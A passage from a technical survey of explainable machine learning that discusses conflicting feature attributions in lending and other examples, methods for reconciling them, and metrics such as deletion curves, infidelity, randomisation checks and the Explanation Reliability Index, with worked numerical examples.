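By this definition, the provider had a better explanation by its own standard and withheld it. The definition is clear, but an outsider can rarely apply it, because the provider may describe its criterion inaccurately or leave out alternatives that it tried. In one test on census data, an auditor who knew the stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in the first 100 cases, eight explanations were worse than the stated criterion allowed. Even a larger sample would not expose a provider that had chosen its criterion after seeing the results and disclosed only that one.

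Randomness makes detection even harder. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An explanation that avoids gender therefore does not necessarily score worse on the usual measures of quality than one that was free to include it.

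Hinns and colleagues favour reproducible, standardized procedures over attempts to detect afterwards whether explanations were selectively chosen. Goethals and colleagues want providers to disclose their method and settings in the short term, followed by agreed standards and independent audits. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives a related reason for outside scrutiny: when only developers use explanations, they produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it.

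Bordt and colleagues go further and consider explanations of individual decisions pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations. Their argument is strong where the provider can freely choose the method, settings and reference data. It is weaker if somebody else fixes these in advance, though the provider would still control the model. Goethals and colleagues also mention a proposal to give loan applicants several explanations, so that applicants benefit from the number of possible explanations. This would help only if the provider did not choose which explanations the applicant received.

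### Showing people a dissenting explanation

Conflicting explanations can also be useful to the person making the decision. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this by asking people to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone get at most 62% right, while the study's main model, a simple linear classifier, got about 87% and a second model, a small neural network, got 79%.

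The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right about 12 of them and wrong about eight. They randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the task and analysed the answers of 178 people, about 45 per version. Everyone saw the main model's prediction, but the accompanying explanation varied:

- no explanation
- the words that LIME identified as supporting the prediction
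- the supporting words, plus the second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that
- the words for and against the prediction, all from the main model

Reingold and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant followed. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the dissenting explanation than with the supporting words alone. It was also lower than with one model's words for and against, so showing evidence on both sides does not fully explain the benefit. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions.

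The dissent seems to have made participants more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting errors. If they followed fewer wrong predictions and their total score stayed the same, they must also have followed fewer correct ones. For example, following the eight wrong predictions 15 percentage points less often would gain 1.2 correct answers on average, and following the 12 correct ones 10 percentage points less often would lose 1.2.

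The trade-off could be worse in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the reviews to include many of the main model's mistakes. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and the more accurate model will be right more often. Extra scepticism is then more likely to lead people to reject correct predictions. It may still be worthwhile when following a wrong prediction does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

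*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides some related evidence. Participants in a small study said that inconsistencies, such as a chatbot changing its answer when challenged, were among the things that affected how much they relied on it. The study aimed to find influences worth testing, not to measure their effects.

Neither study tested the case of the data scientist who has two explanations of one denied loan. In the hotel experiment, the second explanation came with a different prediction from a different model, so it gave participants a reason to doubt the decision itself. Two conflicting attributions for the same prediction do not give a loan officer that reason, because both explain why the same model rejected the application. A closer equivalent to the hotel experiment would be to show the officer a second model's prediction that the loan should be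 approved, with an explanation of that prediction.

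## Methods for reconciling conflicting explanations

A data scientist with two explanations of one denied loan should first find out whether the conflict comes from the settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same model output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error.
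4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not account for the difference.

In the five-feature loan example, a prior default counted against the applicant in explanation A and in the applicant's favour in explanation B. If one method had explained the probability of denial and the other the probability of approval, every sign would have flipped, but credit utilisation kept its sign, so that cannot be the cause. A difference in baselines could be the cause. If the feature counts past defaults and B's reference group averages three, an applicant with one default compares well with that group.

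Step 2 leaves out the path and the perturbation distribution, which Sarpong and Commey say elsewhere that the methods must share. In the earlier model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation use the same output, features and baseline, and both are exact. Their difference would count as substantive under the check, although it comes entirely from the path. Adding the missing choices would fix this, but few conflicts between methods would then count as substantive. The check is most useful for catching mismatched settings, and it doesn't determine which explanation the data scientist should report.

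### Averaging and voting

The simplest way to combine explanations is to average them. For the denied loan, averaging the scores and averaging the ranks give different results:

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior default | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.075 | 1.5 |
| Credit utilisation | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.225 | 1.5 |
| Income | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 3.5 |
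| Loan amount | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.085 | 3.5 |
| Account age | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.005 | 5 |

Averaging the scores moves the prior default down to fourth place, although A ranked it first and B second. Averaging the ranks keeps it tied with credit utilisation at the top, but no longer shows that A and B disagree about its direction. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier voting rule by Roy and colleagues, which keeps the top features that have the same sign in both explanations. Applied to the top three features here, the rule would keep only credit utilisation.

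AGREE averages ranks but gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. One of its agreement measures checks whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another. Pirie and colleagues trained neural networks on eight public datasets, combined the explanations, and used the result to weight features in a separate predictor that predicts each case from its five nearest neighbours. With local explanations, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets. With global explanations, it brought no significant improvement.

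An aggregate scores well on this test if it credits features that predict the outcome, whether or not the network used them. If the network did not use a useful feature, an aggregate that wrongly credited it could score better than a faithful one. The weighting also favours methods that resemble each other. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad usually agree, so including both raises the weight of each. With only two methods, the weights are always equal, so the aggregate is a plain average.

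Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights by testing them. For each prediction, they look for weights $\omega_i$ that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise the error $Q$ of the combined attribution $\phi^\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi^i$. They prove that

$$Q(\phi^{\omega})=\sum_i\omega_i\,Q(\phi^i)-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_i\omega_i\,\bigl\|\gamma_1(\phi^i-\phi^{\omega})\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

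where $\gamma_1$ turns an attribution into a prediction that the test can check, such as how far the output will fall when certain pixels are blurred. Suppose the output really falls by 1, and two attributions predict falls of 0.6 and 1.6. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, or 0.26 on average. An equal mixture predicts 1.1, with a squared error of only 0.01. The improvement of 0.25 is the last term of the formula, which grows with the difference between the methods.

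If the two predictions had been 1.2 and 1.6, no weighted average of them could have reached 1, and the best choice would have been the first attribution alone. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share. Such errors are plausible, because *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

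Decker and colleagues tested their method on 500 images. For each image, they estimated the weights from 50 random changes and scored the result on 200 new changes. The table gives the results for ResNet-18. Instability is how much the attribution changes when the image changes slightly, and infidelity is the error in predicting the effect of blurring pixels. Lower is better for both. Each column uses a different set of seven methods.

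| Explanation | Instability | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 | 2.916 |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights tuned for stability | 0.410 | 2.956 |
| Weights tuned for faithfulness | 0.471 | 2.595 |
| Weights tuned for both | 0.427 | 2.729 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on both measures, so combining explanations does not by itself improve them. The tuned weights did better, and the improvement in infidelity remained when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average value instead of blurring them. In a test that removed the most important pixels, weights tuned for stability did best, but weights tuned for faithfulness did worse than guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method.

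Guided backpropagation was also the most stable single method on ResNet-18. However, Sarpong and Commey report that it fails a basic test of whether its heat map changes substantially when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. A map that depends little on the model can easily be stable, so tuning for stability alone may favour a method that explains very little.

Averaging explanations that measure different things may produce a number that measures none of them. In the credit-account model, the gradient for an applicant with 20 accounts is −1/3 and Integrated Gradients gives +2/3. Their average, +1/6, measures neither the effect of adding accounts nor the contribution of having 20 rather than none. Decker and colleagues partly address this problem by tuning the weights to find the mixture that best predicts the model's response to a particular kind of change.

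But anyone who can state that question may not need the mixture, because a formula by Yeh and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, directly gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Estimating that attribution for every pixel of a large image takes many runs of the model, whereas estimating the mixture's seven weights takes few. With 20 facts about a loan applicant, the direct calculation is manageable, so the case for averaging is weaker in lending than in image recognition.

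### Splitting the data into regions

Averaging explanations does not remove the causes of their conflict. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) reduce one cause, interactions between features, by explaining the model separately in different parts of the data. They compare three methods: SHAP, partial dependence (which shows how the model's average output changes with one feature), and a version of permutation importance. They prove that the three agree when the model has no interactions.

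One example is a model that outputs $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0, and $x_2$ otherwise. Across all the data, the explanation methods disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$. After the data are split at $x_1=0.02$, the model is almost linear within each region and the methods nearly agree.

The FD-Trees algorithm automatically splits the data into regions where features interact less. It runs the model on pairs of records from a sample of 600, copying one feature at a time from one record to the other. It can then use these outputs to estimate the interactions within any region without running the model again. It chooses the split that reduces interactions most, then repeats the search within each resulting region. Three rounds produce up to eight regions.

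Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on 60 tree-based models trained on six datasets. Smaller regions reduce disagreement even when the splits are random, because predictions vary less within them and all the attributions shrink. FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either random splits or an ordinary decision tree that grouped similar predictions. The ordinary tree produced smaller attributions than FD-Trees did, so shrinkage alone does not explain why FD-Trees reduced disagreement more.

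The regions can also reveal behaviour that an overall explanation hides. In a model of credit-card defaults among 30,000 clients of a Taiwanese bank, the first split separated clients who had paid late in September from the rest. A late payment in August raised the average predicted risk for clients who had paid on time in September but lowered it for those who had paid late. Laberge and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern, so a lender would have good reason to investigate it.

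*GRANITE* applies the same idea to dependence between features as well as interactions. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data for a gradient-boosted model of hourly bike rentals.

| Maximum number of regions | Disagreement from interactions | Disagreement from dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 4 | 12% | 16% |
| 8 | 4% | 11% |

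Part of this agreement arises because a regional explanation compares an applicant only with others in the same region, rather than with all applicants. If everyone in the region paid late in September, the explanation attributes none of the prediction to the late payment, even if it was the main reason the applicant's risk was higher than average. A lender would therefore have to report the rule that defines the region along with the attributions.

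The number of regions can also grow too large to be useful. Eight were not enough for a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, and *GRANITE* acknowledges that smoothly varying effects may need many. Suppose a model contains the product of two features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Doubling the number of regions at best halves the typical gap between partial dependence and SHAP. If the model contains four such products with no features in common, each of eight regions results from only three splits, which can narrow the gap for at most three of the products. At least one product therefore keeps its full gap in each region.

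This matters more to an auditor of the whole model than to a single applicant, who belongs to one region and needs only one rule and one set of attributions. Analysts can also limit the number of splits and leave a region unexplained if the methods still conflict there, as Laberge and colleagues suggest for parts of a bank-marketing dataset. *GRANITE* can keep interactions between two features and remove only more complicated ones. With this approach, the bike model needed only one split, between working days and other days, and a chart could show the joint effect of hour and temperature in each region.

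A related approach groups the features instead of the records. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement, and that removing them leaves a single explanation that is best on all the faithfulness measures they consider. In a model of Californian house prices, for instance, an analyst could treat latitude and longitude as one feature, location, whereas FD-Trees split the state into four regions. But grouping loses detail. If all the features formed one group, every method would agree and the explanation would be useless.

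### Keeping only the orderings that good models share

When the conflict comes from several equally accurate models, *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) offers a more cautious remedy, which is to keep only the orderings on which all good models agree. In terms of the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_\epsilon$, feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(f)|>|\phi_j(f)|\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal R_\epsilon$$

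Suppose bankruptcy ranks first, income second and rent third in one model, while income and rent are swapped in another. The consensus ranking puts bankruptcy above the other two but leaves income and rent unordered because the models disagree. Averaging the ranks would show income and rent as tied, which could wrongly suggest that they matter equally in each model.

A rule that keeps an ordering only when every model agrees may keep very little. If each of 20 models independently had a 95% chance of ranking two features in the usual order, all 20 would do so only about 36% of the time. A majority vote would keep more orderings but could produce a cycle. If three models ranked the features bankruptcy > income > rent, income > rent > bankruptcy, and rent > bankruptcy > income, two of the three would put bankruptcy above income, two would put income above rent, and two would put rent above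 bankruptcy.

When a method leaves two features unranked, the missing order is informative. If good models rank income and rent differently, the data do not show which matters more, and a complete ranking would hide that. Knowing this helps a researcher studying loan default more than it helps a rejected applicant.

### Training models so that their explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. They train neural networks to predict accurately and to make two explanation methods agree, by minimising

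$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $s$ is the correlation between the two methods' rankings, $p$ is the correlation between their scores, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but minimising that expression would push the explanations apart.) The two methods were the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

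On Californian housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two explanation methods used in the training rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets tested.

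The training also made the networks more nearly linear, which makes sense because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient at the input equals the average along the path. But being closer to linear was not enough, since networks that became more linear through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, showed almost no improvement in agreement.

Methods that agree after such training could still all be wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for one form of this problem by adding random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, at least one of these features appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with agreement training, compared with more than 98% for random rankings. The explanations had not become meaningless, but the test doesn't show whether they got the order or direction of the useful features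 right.

A better defence is that the new model may be simpler. If it is close to linear, several methods can describe it accurately, so their agreement is genuine. But the model may no longer capture real patterns. In the credit-account example, replacing the curve with a straight line would end the conflict between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but the model would no longer lower the scores of people with too many accounts.

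Training a model so that its explanations agree also removes a warning sign. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that some researchers treat disagreement as evidence that a classifier is not robust and use it as a starting point for an audit. Once developers have trained a model to produce agreement, auditors can no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that the model is robust.

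### Using an interpretable model instead

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin urged developers to "stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions" and use interpretable ones instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues list several interpretable models, including falling rule lists, which are ordered if–then rules with the highest-risk groups first, and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They also mention the objection that such models may sacrifice too much accuracy, particularly compared with large general-purpose models.

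Schwarzschild and colleagues' neural networks were more accurate than linear models, but a linear model was more accurate than a neural network in Krishna and colleagues' experiment on tabular data and in the hotel-review study. A lender therefore has reason to try a simple model before assuming that it needs a complex one. Laberge and colleagues cite work on an intermediate option, hybrid models that use simple rules for some cases and a complex model for the rest without reducing overall accuracy.

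People can see how an interpretable model calculates its predictions, but they can still describe its decisions in different ways. If a linear model gives income a large weight and an applicant has an average income, the gradient is large and the marginal Shapley value is zero. Anyone who can see the weight can work out both numbers and understand why they differ. The lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with when it explains its decision.

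When several interpretable models are equally accurate, the lender still has to choose among them, but it can see what each one relies on and choose openly before any applications arrive. It might, for example, prefer the model whose features applicants can most easily change.

### Trials with users and in industry

Most of these remedies have little or no evidence from users. Pirie and colleagues planned to evaluate AGREE with partners in the oil and gas industry. Decker and colleagues themselves judged that their combined heat maps looked more convincing, which tests plausibility. Schwarzschild and colleagues left open whether people would make better judgements about models trained for agreement. Lenders and clinicians routinely used simple scoring models long before SHAP or LIME existed, but that record does not show how well these models work as a remedy for conflicting explanations.

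Laberge and colleagues tried regional explanations with the helicopter maker Bell Textron, on neural networks that predict the load on pitch links, rotor components that need frequent inspection and replacement. The data covered about 74 hours of load measurements. FD-Trees split the records by how far forward the pilot had tilted a control called the cyclic. Altitude had a larger effect on the predicted load when the control was further forward, which suggested that altitude matters more at high speed. Bell Textron's experts validated this interpretation, but the trial was exploratory and did not test whether regional explanations led to better maintenance decisions.

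## How the reliability of an explanation is measured

A lender with two conflicting explanations of one denied loan could score both and keep the better one, and it would have many metrics to choose from. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, found 362 papers that proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. The papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the review sorted into 41 groups according to how they work. The review covered only metrics that a computer can calculate without asking people, and its search ended in January 2025.

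The largest group, with 119 papers, proposes comparing explanations with a known or human-marked answer. Another 75 papers propose changing features in order of their supposed importance, and 51 propose measuring how long or complicated an explanation is. Half of the groups have five papers or fewer. These figures count proposals, so they don't show how often people use each metric.

Eighteen groups of metrics directly measure faithfulness, and others measure stability, plausibility, brevity or running time. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing an explanation's score with that of a random or very simple one. They also reject four metrics, including one that rewards a heat map for resembling the original picture. A drawing of the picture's edges could score well on that metric without explaining anything.

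For the lender, the most useful distinction is between metrics that score one explanation of one prediction and metrics that score an explanation method in general. The latter usually require a different model or specially built data.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the features one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The area under the curve summarises the result. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ of its $d$ features have new values, it is

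$$\text{Deletion area}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A smaller area is better.

In the denied loan example, the prior default counted against the applicant in explanation A but not in B. Suppose the model gives this applicant a 0.80 probability of denial, the features don't interact, and the test replaces each feature with a typical applicant's value. Replacing the prior default lowers the probability by 0.30, replacing credit utilisation lowers it by 0.20, and replacing loan amount lowers it by 0.05. Replacing account age raises it by 0.02, and replacing income raises it by 0.10.

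| Step | Feature replaced under A | Probability of denial | Feature replaced under B | Probability of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.80 | None | 0.80 |
| 1 | Prior default | 0.50 | Credit utilisation | 0.60 |
| 2 | Credit utilisation | 0.30 | Loan amount | 0.55 |
| 3 | Loan amount | 0.25 | Account age | 0.57 |
| 4 | Account age | 0.27 | Income | 0.67 |
| 5 | Income | 0.37 | Prior default | 0.37 |

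The area is 0.38 for A and 0.60 for B, so A wins. (It had to, because these effects match A's attributions exactly.)

An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the original values, most important first. The output should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the loan example, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.58. Deletion mainly tests whether the top features are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are enough to produce it.

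Both results depend on the replacement values. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including zeros, the population average, a record from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. B could win with the earlier reference group, which averaged three past defaults.

Redundant features can also make the test's results misleading. If annual income and monthly income give a model the same information, replacing one of them may barely change the output, and income will look unimportant. The curves also don't reflect the size of the attributions, so multiplying all of A's numbers by ten would leave its curves unchanged.

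### Infidelity

Infidelity does test the size of the attributions. It treats them as a forecast of how far the output will fall when certain features change, and measures the error of that forecast. For attributions that represent each feature's total contribution, one version is

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb E_S\left[\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{-S})\bigr]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $S$ is a randomly chosen group of features, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{-S}$ is the input after replacing the features in $S$. A perfect score is zero. When the attributions are slopes, such as gradients, the forecast multiplies each one by the size of the change in its feature.

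In the loan example, replacing the default and credit utilisation together lowers the probability of denial by 0.50. The predicted fall under explanation A is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so its squared error is zero. Under explanation B it is −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10, so its squared error is 0.16. The full score is the average squared error over many groups of features.

When features interact, even the best attribution may not reach zero infidelity. In the model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, with replacement values of 0, replacing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does replacing both. If the test gives these three changes equal weight, the Shapley values of 1/2 each have an infidelity of 1/6, while attributions of 2/3 each have an infidelity of 1/9, the lowest possible. The Shapley values are still correct by their own definition, which requires them to add up to the total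 change of 1. A worse infidelity score therefore does not show that an attribution was miscalculated.

Some versions measure the correlation between the forecast changes and the actual changes instead of the error. A good score is then close to 1, but an explanation can get that score even if all its numbers are ten times too large.

### Removing features and retraining

In deletion and infidelity tests, the altered inputs may again be unlike the training data. Remove and Retrain, a method by Hooker and colleagues, avoids this by training a new model on the altered data:

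1. Explain the original model's predictions across the dataset.
2. Remove the top-ranked features from each example, by replacing them with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered examples.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original model's.

For a share $t$ of features removed, the score is the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{Loss}(t)=\text{Accuracy}(f)-\text{Accuracy}(f_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the retrained model. A larger loss suggests that the explanation method found more informative features. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when researchers remove a method's top features, but only to 80% when they remove random ones, the method has found something useful.

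But retraining also changes the model. Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores rent, although the two are almost interchangeable. A faithful explanation would name income. If the lender removes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead and lose almost no accuracy, so the test gives the faithful explanation a poor score. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that retraining tests measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average. They do not assess the explanation of any one prediction.

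### Comparison with a known answer

Of the 119 papers in this group, 69 use answers from people, who might have outlined the object in a picture or marked the words that justify a decision. A high score against these answers shows that an explanation is plausible. The other 50 use synthetic data, for which the researchers know how each label was generated and can try to test faithfulness.

Researchers can build test cases in which they know which parts of the input should determine the prediction. They can calculate labels from a formula that uses only some of the features, or assemble a mosaic of pictures in which only one tile belongs to the predicted class. They can also train a network to change its prediction whenever a small trigger appears in the image, so that the trigger must be the reason for the change.

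One common score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the truly relevant features $G$:

$$\text{Share on relevant features}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

The best score is 1. If only the prior default and credit utilisation mattered in the loan example, A would score 0.75 and B would score 0.66. B has the wrong sign for the prior default but scores nearly as well because this measure ignores signs. Anyone who needs to know whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant has to compare signs as well.

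With synthetic data, the tester knows which features determine the label, but the model may have learned to rely on others. Twelve papers avoid this problem by explaining a model that people can already read, such as a small decision tree or a linear model. Even then, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct explanation. A test that treats a linear model's weights as correct will favour gradients, while one that uses Shapley values will favour SHAP.

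### Randomisation checks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should look different from an explanation of the trained network. To test this, researchers explain a prediction, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and explain the same input again. They often randomise one layer at a time to see when the explanation changes. The score is the similarity between the two explanations, for instance their rank correlation:

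$$\text{Similarity}=\rho\bigl(\phi(f,x),\,\phi(f_{\text{random}},x)\bigr)$$

One test randomizes a trained model's weights and measures how similar its explanations are before and after. A good score is close to zero. If the similarity stays high, the explanation probably depends more on the input than on what the model has learned. A related test compares the trained model's explanations with those of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels.

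Such a test can reveal that a method ignores the model, but passing it does not show that the method describes the model correctly. A method that gave every feature a random number would pass, because its two explanations would have nothing in common.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the reverse test, in which the explanation should not change. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer of the network to cancel it out, so the network's calculations and predictions stayed the same. A high similarity between the explanations before and after this change is therefore good.

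### Local stability

Local stability metrics compare the explanations of similar inputs. One version finds the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, within a distance $r$:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

A lower value means a more stable explanation. Some versions use only neighbours that get the same prediction, so that an explanation is not penalised for changing when the prediction changes.

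In the earlier credit-account model, $f(x)=x-x^2/3$, an applicant with 20 accounts has $x=2$. If the test allows a change of one account either way, the gradient scores 0.67 and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 scores 0.37. The lower score means Integrated Gradients is more stable, but both methods are exact. The gradient changes faster because the model's slope changes faster than its output, so the difference in stability is no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients here.

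Other stability metrics compare repeat runs on the same input, to detect sampling noise.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the idea of stability beyond changes to the input. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which they released in February 2026, rests on four axioms:

- **Small input changes.** A small change to the input should change the explanation by no more than a fixed multiple of its size.
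- **Redundant features.** When one feature becomes a near copy of another, merging them before or after the explanation should give the same result.
- **Smooth evolution.** As a change to the model or the data shrinks towards zero, the reliability score should approach 1.
- **Population changes.** If the population changes slightly, the average explanation should also change only slightly.

The index is based on drift, the expected change in an explanation under small changes of a given kind. With $E(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, $\tau$ for a randomly chosen small change, and $d$ for a measure of distance between explanations,

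$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb E_\tau\Bigl[d\bigl(E(x),E(\tau(x))\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

If two equally likely changes move the explanation by 0.2 and 0.3, the drift is their average, 0.25, and the ERI is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. An explanation that never moves scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as the drift grows. Sengupta and colleagues calculate separate scores for input noise, redundant features, model updates, population changes and consecutive moments in a time series.

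The score can depend on the units. If a lender expressed the same attributions in percentage points instead of probabilities, every number would be 100 times larger. With Euclidean distance, a drift of 0.25 would become 25, and the ERI would fall from 0.8 to about 0.04. Methods would still rank in the same order if they all used the same units, but a fixed pass mark such as 0.8 would mean little. Cosine distance avoids the problem by comparing only the directions of the two explanations, but it ignores differences in their size.

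A more serious flaw is that the redundancy score can register drift even when both explanations are faithful. Suppose a model adds two identical copies of income, each with a value of 1, and the baseline is 0. Each copy gets a credit of 1. If the copies are merged after the explanation, the main definition drops the second credit, which leaves 1. If they are merged beforehand, they become a single feature with a value of 2, which gets a credit of 2. The drift is therefore 1 and the score is 0.5. Adding the two credits instead of dropping one would fix this.

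### ERI scores on four kinds of data

Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on EEG recordings of brain activity, smartphone sensor data for recognising activities such as walking and sitting, electricity load in five Norwegian zones, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used small neural networks for the first three datasets and ResNet-18 for the photographs. For SHAP, they used DeepSHAP, a version for neural networks.

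| Data | Method | Input noise | Redundant features | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.682 |
| EEG | SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.841 |
| Activity recognition | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.323 |
| Activity recognition | SHAP | 0.755 | 0.765 | −0.289 |
| Electricity load | Integrated Gradients | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| Electricity load | SHAP | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.559 |
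| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.987 |

Integrated Gradients was more stable than SHAP under input noise and redundancy on all three datasets that allow a comparison, but SHAP was more stable under model updates on the EEG data. A single average would hide such differences. The three scores for Integrated Gradients on activity recognition average 0.77, but the lowest is 0.32. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score alongside the average.

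The exact values need caution because the paper is inconsistent about what they measure. Its main table labels the figures for the first three datasets as drift, for which lower is better, while its appendices treat most of the same figures as scores, for which higher is better. The table above follows the appendices. The −0.289 cannot be a drift or an ERI, since neither can be negative, but it may be a cosine similarity, which one appendix uses for model updates. Other parts of the appendices appear to calculate the score as one minus the drift. This barely changes the score when the drift is tiny, but a drift of 0.25 would give 0.75 instead of 0.80.

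The scores over time are even harder to compare. In the paper's text, Integrated Gradients scores 0.977 on EEG and about 0.95 on electricity load, which suggests that it is very stable on both. But the averages across methods are 0.58 for EEG and 0.93 for load, a gap the paper attributes to the nature of the data. The main table lists 0.0236 for Integrated Gradients on EEG, which gives the score of 0.977 if it is read as a drift. The low EEG average probably comes from treating such drifts as scores.

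The CIFAR-10 test shows why a high ERI does not imply a good explanation. Integrated Gradients' heat maps barely changed when the researchers added noise to the photographs. Yet the heat maps mostly highlighted edges, and the deletion curve did not fall steadily as the researchers removed the pixels that the method had ranked as important.

Sengupta and colleagues also suggest using the index to choose between versions of a model saved during training. In six of ten training runs of a load-forecasting model, the version with the most stable explanations was also the most accurate, according to their table. In the other four, they report that its validation loss was worse by less than 1% to 2%. This could help a lender that retrains its model often and doesn't want the stated reasons for its decisions to change without cause.

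### A perfect score for a constant explanation

A method that returned the same attributions for every applicant would have no drift, so it would score a perfect 1 for stability over time. Sengupta and colleagues included such a method in one of their tests. They also measured usefulness by fitting a simple model to the features that each method ranked highest. The constant method scored 1 for stability, but the simple model built from it explained none of the variation in the outcome. Gradient\*Input scored only 0.21 for stability, but the model built from it explained 87% of the variation.

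The authors reply that the index complements measures of faithfulness. They call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation and propose combining the index with a requirement that the explanation be useful.

Stability over time is clearly not sufficient to make an explanation reliable, but calling it necessary is too strong. In the authors' own test, the most useful method was the least stable over time. A faithful explanation also has to change when what the model bases its prediction on changes, for example when a person wearing a sensor stands up and starts walking. The authors accept that explanations should shift then, but the formula counts every shift as drift.

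MCIR, the paper's own explanation method, shows the danger of aiming for a perfect score. It measures how much information a feature adds about the output beyond what related features provide, and it scores 1 by construction. But according to the paper's proof, when two features are exact copies, both get an attribution of zero. If income decided every loan and appeared twice in the data, MCIR would give neither copy any credit, and a rejected applicant would get a supposedly reliable explanation that left out the only reason for the decision.

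### Quantus and OpenXAI

Researchers can calculate many of these metrics with software toolkits. Quantus, which Hedström and colleagues described in 2023, had 27 metrics for feature attributions in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation (whether a heat map highlights the right region), complexity, randomisation and axioms. OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, had 11 metrics for faithfulness and stability. Six of them are the agreement measures that Krishna and colleagues used to compare two explanations. OpenXAI uses them to compare an explanation with the known weights of a logistic regression.

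The toolkits standardised the calculations, so two teams that choose the same metric and settings can get comparable results. Users still have to choose the metric, the replacement values, the amount of noise and the number of top features. Neither toolkit became the single standard. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 86 metrics across 17 toolkits.

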